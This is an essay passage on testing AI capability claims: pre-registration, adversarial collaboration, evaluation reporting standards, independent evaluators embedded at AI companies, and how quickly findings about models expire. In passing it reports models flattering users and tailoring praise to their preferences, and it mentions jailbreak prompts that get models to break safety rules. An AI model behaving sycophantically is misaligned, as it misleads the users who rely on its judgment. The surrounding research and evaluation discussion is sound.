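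An outsider who runs the test can catch that trick and count the attempts, as First Proof's organizers did. The public then has to trust the outsider. First Proof has taken unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it says none of the money pays its board or editors. Its organizers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models, according to Harvard FAS. This kept the second round open to inspection, but the most impressive results in AI mathematics have come from inside the companies. To check claims about those systems, outsiders would have to bring sealed questions to a company's machines and watch the runs. They would still have to trust the company about which model was answering.

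## Agreeing the test, the judge and the reporting rules in advance

Good records show what happened in a test, but the two sides can still argue about what should count. The booster may call three of the tasks unfair after a low score, and the skeptic may call the pass mark too easy after a high one. Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis, the method and the decision rule before collecting any data. Either side can still object afterwards, but everyone can see that the rule was set before the results were known.

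### What a registration fixes

Choices that seem harmless one at a time can lead even an honest tester to a false result. Suppose two models are equally good and a tester compares them at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the tester checks five times as the runs come in, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the chance of reporting a false difference rises to about 14%. If the tester waits until the end but tries ten unrelated ways of scoring the answers, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

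Reasonable analysts make different choices when analyzing the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 project in which researchers reanalyzed the data behind published findings in the social and behavioral sciences. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original figure. If a bet depends on whether a model scores above 80%, the choice of analysis could decide who wins.

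For a test of a model, a registration needs ten entries:

| Entry | What to write down | Reply it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence under test | "That isn't what I meant" |
| Snapshot | The dated version, and what happens if the company withdraws it midway | "That was the wrong model" |
| Harness | The code, tools, reasoning effort and budget | "The settings were wrong" |
| Tasks | The task population, how to draw from it, and who keeps the items secret | "Those tasks weren't typical" |
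| Prompts | The final wording, or who may tune it and for how long | "A better prompt would have worked" |
| Runs | The number per task, and when to stop | "It was an unlucky run" |
| Grading | The answer key, who grades, and whether they know which system wrote the answer | "The judge was biased" |
| Exclusions | Which faults cancel a run, and who decides this without seeing the score | "That run shouldn't count" |
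| Decision rule | The scores at which each side wins, and any range that settles nothing | "That was close enough" |
| Concessions | The sentence each side will publish if it loses | "I was right anyway" |

People tend to leave out the last entry, perhaps because it is embarrassing to write, but it is a good check on the first. If a skeptic can't think of anything they would concede after a perfect score, the test has nothing to do with what they believe, and it is better to learn that before paying for the test.

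A registered plan can turn out to be wrong, for example because the answer key contains errors or a server fails unexpectedly. Under the guidelines, researchers should record and justify each departure from the plan when it happens, and report both the original and the revised analysis if they change the main measure. NinjaHawk did something similar with LiveNerf's faulty questions. A correction made this way can still persuade a doubter, who can see what the result would have been without it.

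The guidelines are for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system. They don't cover tests of a model working alone, but much of their advice carries over. Researchers should choose one primary outcome and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They should also register the grading criteria, the grounds for excluding participants and the conditions for stopping early, and keep to one model version throughout. For a new claim, the guidelines set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of 0.05. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are more reliable, a limitation noted in the guidelines.

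A private plan proves little, because its author could have written it after seeing the scores. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* is a funding pitch for a tool meant to let a third party verify that the criteria came before the results. A public registry with dated versions is one way to do this. Another is to publish a hash of the plan, which works even if the plan has to stay secret until the test is over. First Proof kept its answers secret in a similar way, by encrypting them.

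### What happened when psychologists registered their studies

The clearest evidence that agreeing the rules in advance changes what researchers report comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 registered reports. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

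The comparison was observational, and the two groups of studies differed in other ways. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often ones that people already doubted. But even among the reports that tested new hypotheses, only about half found support. The choice of topics alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Registered reports both limit how far researchers can adjust the analysis and stop journals from rejecting disappointing results. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributes, so it is weaker evidence for ordinary pre-registration, which comes with no promise to publish. I suspect the promise matters at least as much in AI, where a company can run a test privately and mention it only if the score is good. Two sides who register a test should therefore also agree who will publish the result, and by when.

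### Chatbots as medical assistants

A trial of medical chatbots shows the uses and limits of registration. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, ran the trial with colleagues and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

The 1,298 participants were members of the public in the UK. They read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to decide what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-step scale from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Bean and colleagues assigned them at random to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a chatbot, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

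| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models were given the whole scenario when tested alone, but in the trial they had only what participants told them, and people left out important details, so the gap between the rows doesn't mean that the models had less medical knowledge in the trial. The models also offered several possible conditions, and participants didn't always pick the right one. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

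A booster would have been right to say that these models could recognize common conditions from a written description, but wrong to say that they would help the public do so, at least for these scenarios. The registered outcome was what the participants themselves concluded. Registering it in advance mattered because the models mentioned a relevant condition in most of the conversations, and a team hoping for a good result could have made that the headline after seeing the data.

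Registering the trial could not keep its models from going out of date. All three came out in the spring of 2024, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the month the trial appeared. A reader deciding whether to trust a chatbot at the end of 2026 can fairly object that the trial tested products hardly anyone still uses.

The objection is weaker for naming conditions than for choosing the level of care. More medical knowledge could hardly have improved the naming of conditions, since the models already scored 94.9% when they had all the facts, but there was much more room to improve on the level of care. A newer model might also ask better questions and so get the missing facts out of people, which could be tested by repeating the trial with current models. The repeat would need real participants, because when Bean and colleagues replaced them with simulated patients played by a language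 model, the simulated patients did better than the real ones.

Registering a study therefore doesn't keep its results from going out of date. It can even make the problem slightly worse, because a team that commits to one model version can't switch when a better one arrives halfway through. Switching would be worse still, since nobody would know which model the result described. But a team can publish the scenarios, the chat interface and the analysis code with the plan, so that repeating the trial takes weeks instead of another two years.

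### Designing the test with an opponent

Registration commits only the people who register. If a booster plans a test alone, a skeptic can reasonably say that the booster chose tasks the model was good at. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results design the study together, usually with a neutral person to settle disagreements.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended the method for years, then used it in a dispute about income and happiness, which he lost. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using reports of people's feelings collected through a phone app, found that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as the go-between,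 and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being* in 2023.

They found that happiness did level off at an income of around $100,000, but only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. For everyone else it kept rising. Kahneman accepted that his general conclusion had been wrong. Most people had answered his survey's simple yes-or-no questions cheerfully, so the survey had in effect measured unhappiness and couldn't separate the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth had something to concede too, because his averages had hidden the group for whom the older finding was true.

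An earlier case more closely resembles a dispute about prompts. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they helped set than towards goals they were given. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they jointly designed a series of experiments, published in 1988. A difference in instructions explained most of the disagreement. Erez's experimenters had told people their goals curtly, whereas Latham's had explained the reasons for them. Two teams testing the same model with different harnesses could easily disagree for the same kind of reason, and neither would find the cause by rereading its own results.

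The method works less well when nothing observable will happen soon. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. After eight weeks of discussion, the typical estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% among the worried group and about 0.1% among the skeptics. They came to understand each other's views better, but no experiment they could run would have proved either group wrong. Most capability claims are easier to test because the model is available today.

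Both sides also have to want an answer. Kahneman had a reputation for changing his mind and little to lose by it. A company about to release a product, or a commentator whose readers want skepticism, has more to lose. A bet such as the one between Alexander and Vitor can help by making it more awkward to refuse than to accept.

### Shared rules for testing and reporting

Negotiating every entry from scratch takes a long time, and most people who publish a score have no opponent to negotiate with. Shared standards could supply default entries.

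At present much of the basic information is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The 96.5% figure probably overstates how often settings are undisclosed, because some may be in technical reports that never reached the database. But a reader looking at a leaderboard would have the same trouble finding them.

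An Evaluation Card brings together what is known about the benchmark, the model and the run. It also traces a headline number to the subset and scoring rule behind it, since "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several different tests. The cards are filled in automatically from existing databases, because earlier schemes that asked people to complete long forms were not widely adopted. Decisions made before the run seldom leave a public trace, so Reuel and colleagues left them out and refer readers to registrations instead. A card can show that a tester used a pass mark of 80%, but not whether the tester chose it before seeing the score.

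*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports also describe the evaluators, including who they are, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Most of the reports examined for the proposal left out the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

Governments have concentrated on how to run the tests. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and compares writing down the criteria in advance to pre-registration in science. In February, NIST (2026) reported that the early consensus from its AI center's discussions of these questions with other governments reflected many of the center's own efforts.

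In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out that consensus in a document, *Best Practice*. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The document's glossary calls pre-registration best practice and describes a demanding version, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments, and even a draft report, before they start setting up the model. But the step-by-step advice doesn't include registering the plan, so an evaluator who follows only the steps could miss it.

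The document's most useful advice is about tuning. Evaluators should divide the questions into three non-overlapping sets: a handful for exploring, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. They should also record the settings they tried and rejected. This resembles the elicitation budget described earlier and prevents the same bias. But the percentages suit only large benchmarks and, according to a footnote, the absolute number of questions matters more than the share. With 100 questions, about 25 would remain for the final score, and a score of 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

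The document covers only existing automated tests and leaves out how to interpret the results. It also excludes agents, which are systems that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Many of the liveliest disputes of 2026, including the one over ARC-AGI-3, are about agents or the harness around a model. After the network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed how to test whole systems and what evaluators should disclose among the questions they had not settled. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* later set out the Canadian government's own proposals on disclosure, which include giving other evaluators enough detail to repeat a test where possible.

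Evals-Consensus, also known as AI Evaluation Consensus, tried to find out what the people involved would accept, using a public consultation and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of proposals separately, see a summary of the others' ratings, and then rate the proposals again, usually without knowing who said what. This makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the rest. The panel members came from four groups, among them AI companies, auditors and regulators, and they agreed on 27 practices. By June 2026, Evals-Consensus had published guidance on building, documenting, maintaining and reporting evaluations, along with a statement of support signed by people and organizations around the world, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

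Agreement among rivals is valuable because none of them can easily dismiss a practice as the other side's idea, but it doesn't show that the practice works. A Delphi study also tends to favor proposals that burden nobody very much, and companies, auditors and regulators have different stakes in disclosure. A company would like to protect its methods, an auditor needs to publish enough to be believed, and a regulator needs enough information to act on. The standards also have some of the same people behind them. David Manheim, whom Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces as the consensus project's head of methodology, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, so the two are not wholly independent support for the same ideas.

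### What binds anyone to the rules

Very little obliges a company to follow these proposals. The NIST draft is voluntary, the network's document is guidance, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately made every field of their cards optional, so a company can ignore all three and still announce a record score.

The closest thing to an obligation is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to make their evaluations reproducible and to show that the results are sound and carry over to real conditions. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The code's requirements cover only the evaluations companies carry out to assess serious risks, so they wouldn't stop a company from exaggerating its model's skill at mathematics in an advertisement.

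Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, for the news site CalMatters, that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, though lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a quicker route than legislation, in which companies agree on one way to run the public benchmarks and sign a joint report of the results, with older models included. A company that had signed would find it awkward to blame the method when a rival came out ahead, and it could no longer choose the settings that favour its own model.

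For now, the enforceable rules are mostly in private contracts. A journal can refuse a paper, the loser of a bet has to pay, and a company can promise an outside evaluator the right to publish.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories said that evaluators should have full control over what they write and should disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the arrangement. They also said that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. They also asked companies to let several evaluators in and let them report where they disagree, which would give outsiders some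 idea of how much a verdict depends on the judge.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

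One of those others is the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. The open letter also rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025, so Accenture seems to fall short of the letter's condition.

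OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A few months can be long enough for the model to be replaced, and the company could then dismiss a critical report as being about the old model.

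An evaluator with this kind of employee-level access could confirm things that outsiders can't, such as which model produced a famous proof, how much computing power it used and how many attempts failed. The public may still not see much of the evidence. METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

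METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than removing material without telling readers. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A booster or a skeptic who suspects that METR chose the wrong one can't check, so the public has to trust METR's opinion instead of repeating the test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

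The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for its members, is full of loopholes. By his reading, its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company being evaluated, used to consult for it or are waiting for a job offer from it, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who is assessing his sister's company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. The evaluator worries that he would lose both the job and his next invitation if he wrote a harsh report.

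The story is made up, and it isn't evidence that any real evaluator has softened a report. But as long as companies choose their evaluators, every evaluator has a reason to want to be invited back, even one with no shares, no relatives in the industry and no wish to change jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the companies and the auditors. It would also let auditors choose their own measures and send full reports to company boards, and sometimes to regulators, even when the public sees a shortened version.

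METR or any other evaluator could also act without waiting for new rules by publishing, before an evaluation begins, the questions it means to answer and the findings that would lead it to each conclusion. The company might still remove evidence from the final report, but neither the company nor the evaluator could quietly change the threshold after seeing the evidence.

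## Judging how long a result stays true

A test with agreed rules still measures only the model tested. By the time most people read the result, its developer has usually released a newer model, and readers have to judge how far the old result applies to the new one.

### How old the evidence usually is

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies from the year to July 2026 and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so these figures describe only that collection. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) calculated the lag for a much larger set of 5,775 medical studies. For those published in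 the spring of 2026, it averaged about 18 months and had been growing.

Some users switch to newer models much faster. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic through Vercel, which serves software developers, goes to models less than two months old. Developers can often switch models by changing a line of code, so they probably switch faster than most users.

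An old test does little harm if readers can see that it is old, but often they can't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Of the papers whose full text they could process, only 18.4% stated when the test took place. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested.

They also measured how far the tested models trailed the best one available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, but they had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the gap.

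Boosters can therefore fairly complain that people quote old tests as current. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 article that said doctoral students "consistently outperform" generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The AI was GPT-4o, from 2024. Turner does not object to the study's design, and the article's discussion section mentions the limitation, but someone who reads only the conclusion would think it was about AI in 2026.

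The conclusion might still be true of newer models. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Someone has to run the test again on the newer models to find out.

### Fifty findings, tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings. They ran each one's test on a panel of 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then compared the trend's value on September 30, 2026 with the original:

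*e* = effect in current models / effect in the original paper.

A finding counted as expired if *e* was 0.2 or less. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. That finding expires when the fitted rate drops to 11%, a fifth of the original rate. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both rarely invented citations, though some other models still invent them.

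| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B but not that B is A, inventing names of software packages, favoring longer answers when judging |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
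| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring the model's own work when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the findings had expired or weakened within 15 months of publication.

The failures that disappeared were mostly on tasks with a right answer. Developers can easily measure such failures and train models to avoid them, which may be why they disappeared first. Two of the findings concern sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Models became much less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but their praise followed the user's preferences more closely than before. Excessive praise is harder to identify, and users may like it. The claim that "models are sycophantic" could refer to giving in under pressure or to tailoring praise.

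The counts by topic are less informative. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. Three of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers persisted or strengthened, compared with eight of the other 40. With so few findings, that difference could easily be chance.

The 44% also isn't a reliable estimate of how often findings in general expire. People cite a finding widely because it is striking, and a striking result is more likely to be partly luck, like the best result from 20 prompts. Some of the effect might therefore have faded even if the researchers had retested the original model. Developers also have more reason to fix a well-known failure, such as chatbots miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so an obscure one may last longer.

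Reusing the original prompts keeps the comparison simple, but newer models may have been trained on those prompts and on articles explaining the earlier models' mistakes. The problem is worst for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Developers can block a published jailbreak without making the model much safer against new ones, so a drop in the success rate of old jailbreaks probably overstates the improvement.

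The verdicts also depend on a cutoff and a fitted line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *e* was 0.30 in July 2024 and fell by 0.05 a year. By the end of September 2026 it would be 0.19, and the finding would have expired. If it fell by 0.04 a year instead, it would be 0.21, and the finding would only have weakened. The panel can't distinguish slopes that close, so findings near the cutoff could receive either verdict. The estimated expiry dates are even less certain for findings from 2023, because the panel has no models from the first months after publication.

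A trend across 20 models doesn't describe any particular one. Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. A buyer considering a small, cheap model should look at that model's results instead of the overall verdict on whether the finding has expired.

None of this makes it likely that most of these findings are still as true as they were. The broad result that well-known failures tend to shrink within a year or two would hold even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

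### Medical questions without the picture

A study of AI in medicine shows why a result can be out of date for one claim and not for another. In the study's 2025 preprint, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with medical images. They took two of the question sets from the journals NEJM and JAMA. For most of the later tests they used 175 NEJM questions that, in the judgment of clinicians, nobody could answer without the image. They then altered the questions in various ways. These are GPT-5's scores:

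| Change to the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the images from the NEJM set | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the images from the JAMA set | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the images from the 175 questions that need them | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the answer options, without images | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the answer options, with images | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Swap all the wrong options for irrelevant ones, without images | 37.7% | 20.0% |
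| Swap all the wrong options for irrelevant ones, with images | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Replace the image so that a different option is correct (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Without the images, GPT-5 scored nearly twice the 20% expected from random guessing on questions that supposedly required them. When the wrong options came from unrelated questions, its score fell to chance, which suggests that the original options had supplied many of the clues. It may also have seen some of the questions in training, since many are online.

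Other parts of the evidence are weaker. With the options shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without images and eight more with them. Gu and colleagues took the loss as a sign that the model relied on the order of the options, but thought the gain was probably due to chance or to the images making the wrong options less distracting. The two changes are similar in size, so the loss deserves as much suspicion as the gain, although the other models they tested also lost points without images. The last row is more striking, because a model that reads the image should change its answer when the image changes. But Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some replacement images may have been harder to read than the originals.

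The prompt told models to reply only with an option. Guessing from weak clues is sensible in an exam, but in a clinic it would be better to say that the image is missing. The older GPT-4o often refused to answer, and scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images. The newer model behaved worse on this point, so a buyer can't assume that good behavior in one model will carry over to the next.

*Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in June 2026, and critics dismissed it because its models were out of date. That objection is reasonable when someone cites GPT-5's scores as evidence about the models of late 2026. But it doesn't apply to the study's criticism of the benchmarks, because a newer model doesn't change the questions. If a model can answer 83% of the JAMA questions without seeing a picture, a high score on them is poor evidence that any model can read medical images.

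An outside re-run of the study's published code with newer models reportedly scored 79 out of 100, against 69 for an older model. That would be evidence of progress, but its strength depends on how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong. Suppose both models answered the same 100 questions once. If the newer one got 12 right that the older one missed, and missed two that the older one got right, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If those counts were 30 and 20, the chance would be about 20%. Both cases give the same totals, so anyone re-running a study should publish the result for each question.

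A higher score doesn't show that a model is less fragile. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on the normal questions and from 69% to 79% on the altered ones still loses 11 points when the questions change. Gu and colleagues had already seen scores on altered questions rise from one generation to the next while the fragility remained. Anyone claiming that a newer model is less fragile needs its scores on both sets of questions and a smaller gap between them.

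### Why "cannot" needs a date

The simplest fix is to include the model and the date in the claim. "GPT-5 lost 32 points in 2025 when testers replaced the images" will still be true in 2030, while "AI cannot read medical images" may already be false. A skeptic who writes the first sentence gives up only the suggestion that the result covers every later model, which the test didn't support.

Claims that a model *can* do something need dates as well, and so do safety records. A booster who dismisses an old failure as irrelevant can't rely on an old success either. The company may withdraw the model or change the product around it without notice, and the next model may lose an ability or a good habit, as GPT-4o's successor apparently did when it guessed instead of refusing.

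Iacono argues that rankings and statements about what AI can or can't do are likely to change with the next major release, whereas findings about people and institutions may last longer. Even those findings can depend partly on the model, as with the finding in Bean's trial of medical chatbots that people leave out important details. Iacono presents this classification as a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts which results will expire.

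### When several generations fail

A failure that survives several generations of models is better evidence of a lasting weakness than one model's failure. Suppose half of all failures are easy to fix and half are stubborn, and each new generation has a 50% chance of fixing an easy one and a 10% chance of fixing a stubborn one. If a failure survives one new generation, the odds that it is stubborn are 0.9 to 0.5, or nearly two to one. After four generations, the odds are 0.9⁴ to 0.5⁴, or more than ten to one.

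With these invented numbers, a failure that has lasted four generations would still have about a 13% chance of being fixed in the next one. A skeptic who points out that "models have failed at this since 2023" therefore has good evidence that the problem is hard or neglected, but no evidence that the failure is permanent.

Counting models instead of generations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, so eight models released in one season may all fail for the same reason. A skeptic should also name the failure before seeing whether it lasts. Of Queen and Zou's 50 findings, 11 lasted and 22 expired, so someone choosing afterward could present the 11 as the deep limits of language models without mentioning the 22.

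A flaw in the test can also make every generation of models fail. Some River Crossing puzzles in the Apple study had no solution, so any model would have scored zero on them. Answer keys go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2026) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge and found a considerable portion of the questions outdated. If the key still names a president who has left office, a model that correctly names the current one is marked wrong.

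### "The next model will do it"

This reply is a forecast, possibly a good one, but a company that has to choose software this month will be using the model that failed.

Skeptics can fairly complain that if developers release a new model every three months and a careful study takes nine, every study will be about an old model when it appears. A booster could then dismiss every study without reading it, and no failure would ever count. Iacono's collection suggests that this is close to the real situation, since a booster could dismiss at least part of 35 of the 40 studies on these grounds.

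A booster who says "that was the old model" should name the newer one and predict its score on the same kind of test, so that the claim can be proved wrong. If the original researchers have published their code, checking the prediction may take only a few hours. Until someone checks it, the old result remains the best evidence on that test, though weaker than when it was new.

If the better model doesn't exist yet, the forecast needs a deadline and a pass mark. For the medical questions, a booster might say, "By June 30, 2027, at least one publicly available model will lose no more than five points when testers replace the images in 200 new questions." The testers would need clinicians to confirm that the new images are as easy to read as the old ones. If no model passes by the deadline, the forecast is wrong, even if one passes later.

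Queen and Zou's results offer a rough starting point for such forecasts. About four in five of the findings expired or weakened, so a forecast that newer models would do better was usually right. A forecast that newer models wouldn't have the problem at all was right less than half the time, even for famous problems that developers had good reason to fix. Boosters tend to predict that a problem will disappear but cite evidence that models will improve. Skeptics who predict that a failure will last should accept the same kind of deadline, as Marcus did when he offered his bet on pictures with a deadline of the end of 2027.

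### Running an old test again

Iacono found that only three of the 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Repeating everything after each release would be expensive, so he suggests choosing in advance a small set of cases that could change the conclusion, such as borderline questions and the most serious failures. Researchers would rerun that set when a major successor appears, when the tools around the model change, or on a fixed date. They would publish the outcome as a dated addition and leave the original analysis unchanged.

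A small set is most useful for showing when to repeat the full test. If the old model failed all 20 chosen cases and its successor passes 15, the old conclusion needs a full retest. If the successor passes only one, the conclusion probably still holds, though only for that kind of case. The set can also miss new kinds of failure, because the researchers chose it from the old model's mistakes. Iacono leaves open whether such small tests predict the results of full ones.

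Anyone repeating a study on a newer model should first try to reproduce the original score on the original model. Otherwise a difference in the software could look like progress. Reproducing the score becomes impossible once the company retires the model, and in medicine that can happen before the study is published. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) tracks papers that appeared after the model they used had been retired.

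Published code makes the rest fairly easy. Wheeler (2026), in *LLMs for Mortals 6 months later*, re-ran all 264 code examples in his programming book about six months after its release. Most still worked, but three of the models were no longer available. One of them, Claude 3 Haiku, had been the cheap model in a comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was now Anthropic's cheapest model, so Wheeler compared it with the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 instead. The two were nearly identical on his 20 test cases, and he again concluded there was no reason to pay more.

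His advice still held, but the original result compared two particular models and the new one compares a different pair. With only 20 cases, either comparison could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Reporting both results with their dates shows readers that the advice has held twice on small tests, which a single undated sentence about cheap models would not show.

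## A complete test worked through with numbers

The dispute in this section is invented, but both slogans have real counterparts. In June 2026 the bookkeeping company Pilot announced Meridian, an AI product meant to do all of a firm's bookkeeping (Gaetano, 2026, *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*). *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, from the benchmark company Mercor, lists as its first finding that "Frontier agents cannot yet reliably close the books".

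In this invented example, a skeptic says current models cannot reliably reconcile a small firm's accounts from raw documents, and a booster says they can. Reconciling accounts means comparing two records of the same money, such as a bank statement and the firm's books, and explaining every difference.

### The agreed claim

After some argument, the two sides sign this:

> In January 2027, version V of model M will reconcile one month's accounts for fictional small American firms, working from their invoices, bills, receipts and bank statements. Each run may cost up to $10, and nobody helps after it starts. A run succeeds if it finds every discrepancy, reports no false ones, and gets every corrected balance right to the cent. Averaged over the task population, at least 80% of runs will succeed.

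The third sentence matters because it says what the 80% is a percentage of. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks, each with a list of grading criteria. Claude Fable 5 led with 56.4% of the criteria met, but it met all of a task's criteria on only 9.5% of single attempts. Without the third sentence, one side could count criteria met while the other counted attempts that met every criterion, and they could reach opposite verdicts from the same answers.

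The spending cap alone could also decide the result. When Benchek and colleagues raised the cap from $1 to $50 per task, Fable 5's score rose from 11.8% to 55.2%, while Meta's cheaper Muse Spark 1.1 gained less than five points. The booster therefore gets to propose the cap, and chooses $10 because model M's scores on practice tasks stop rising there.

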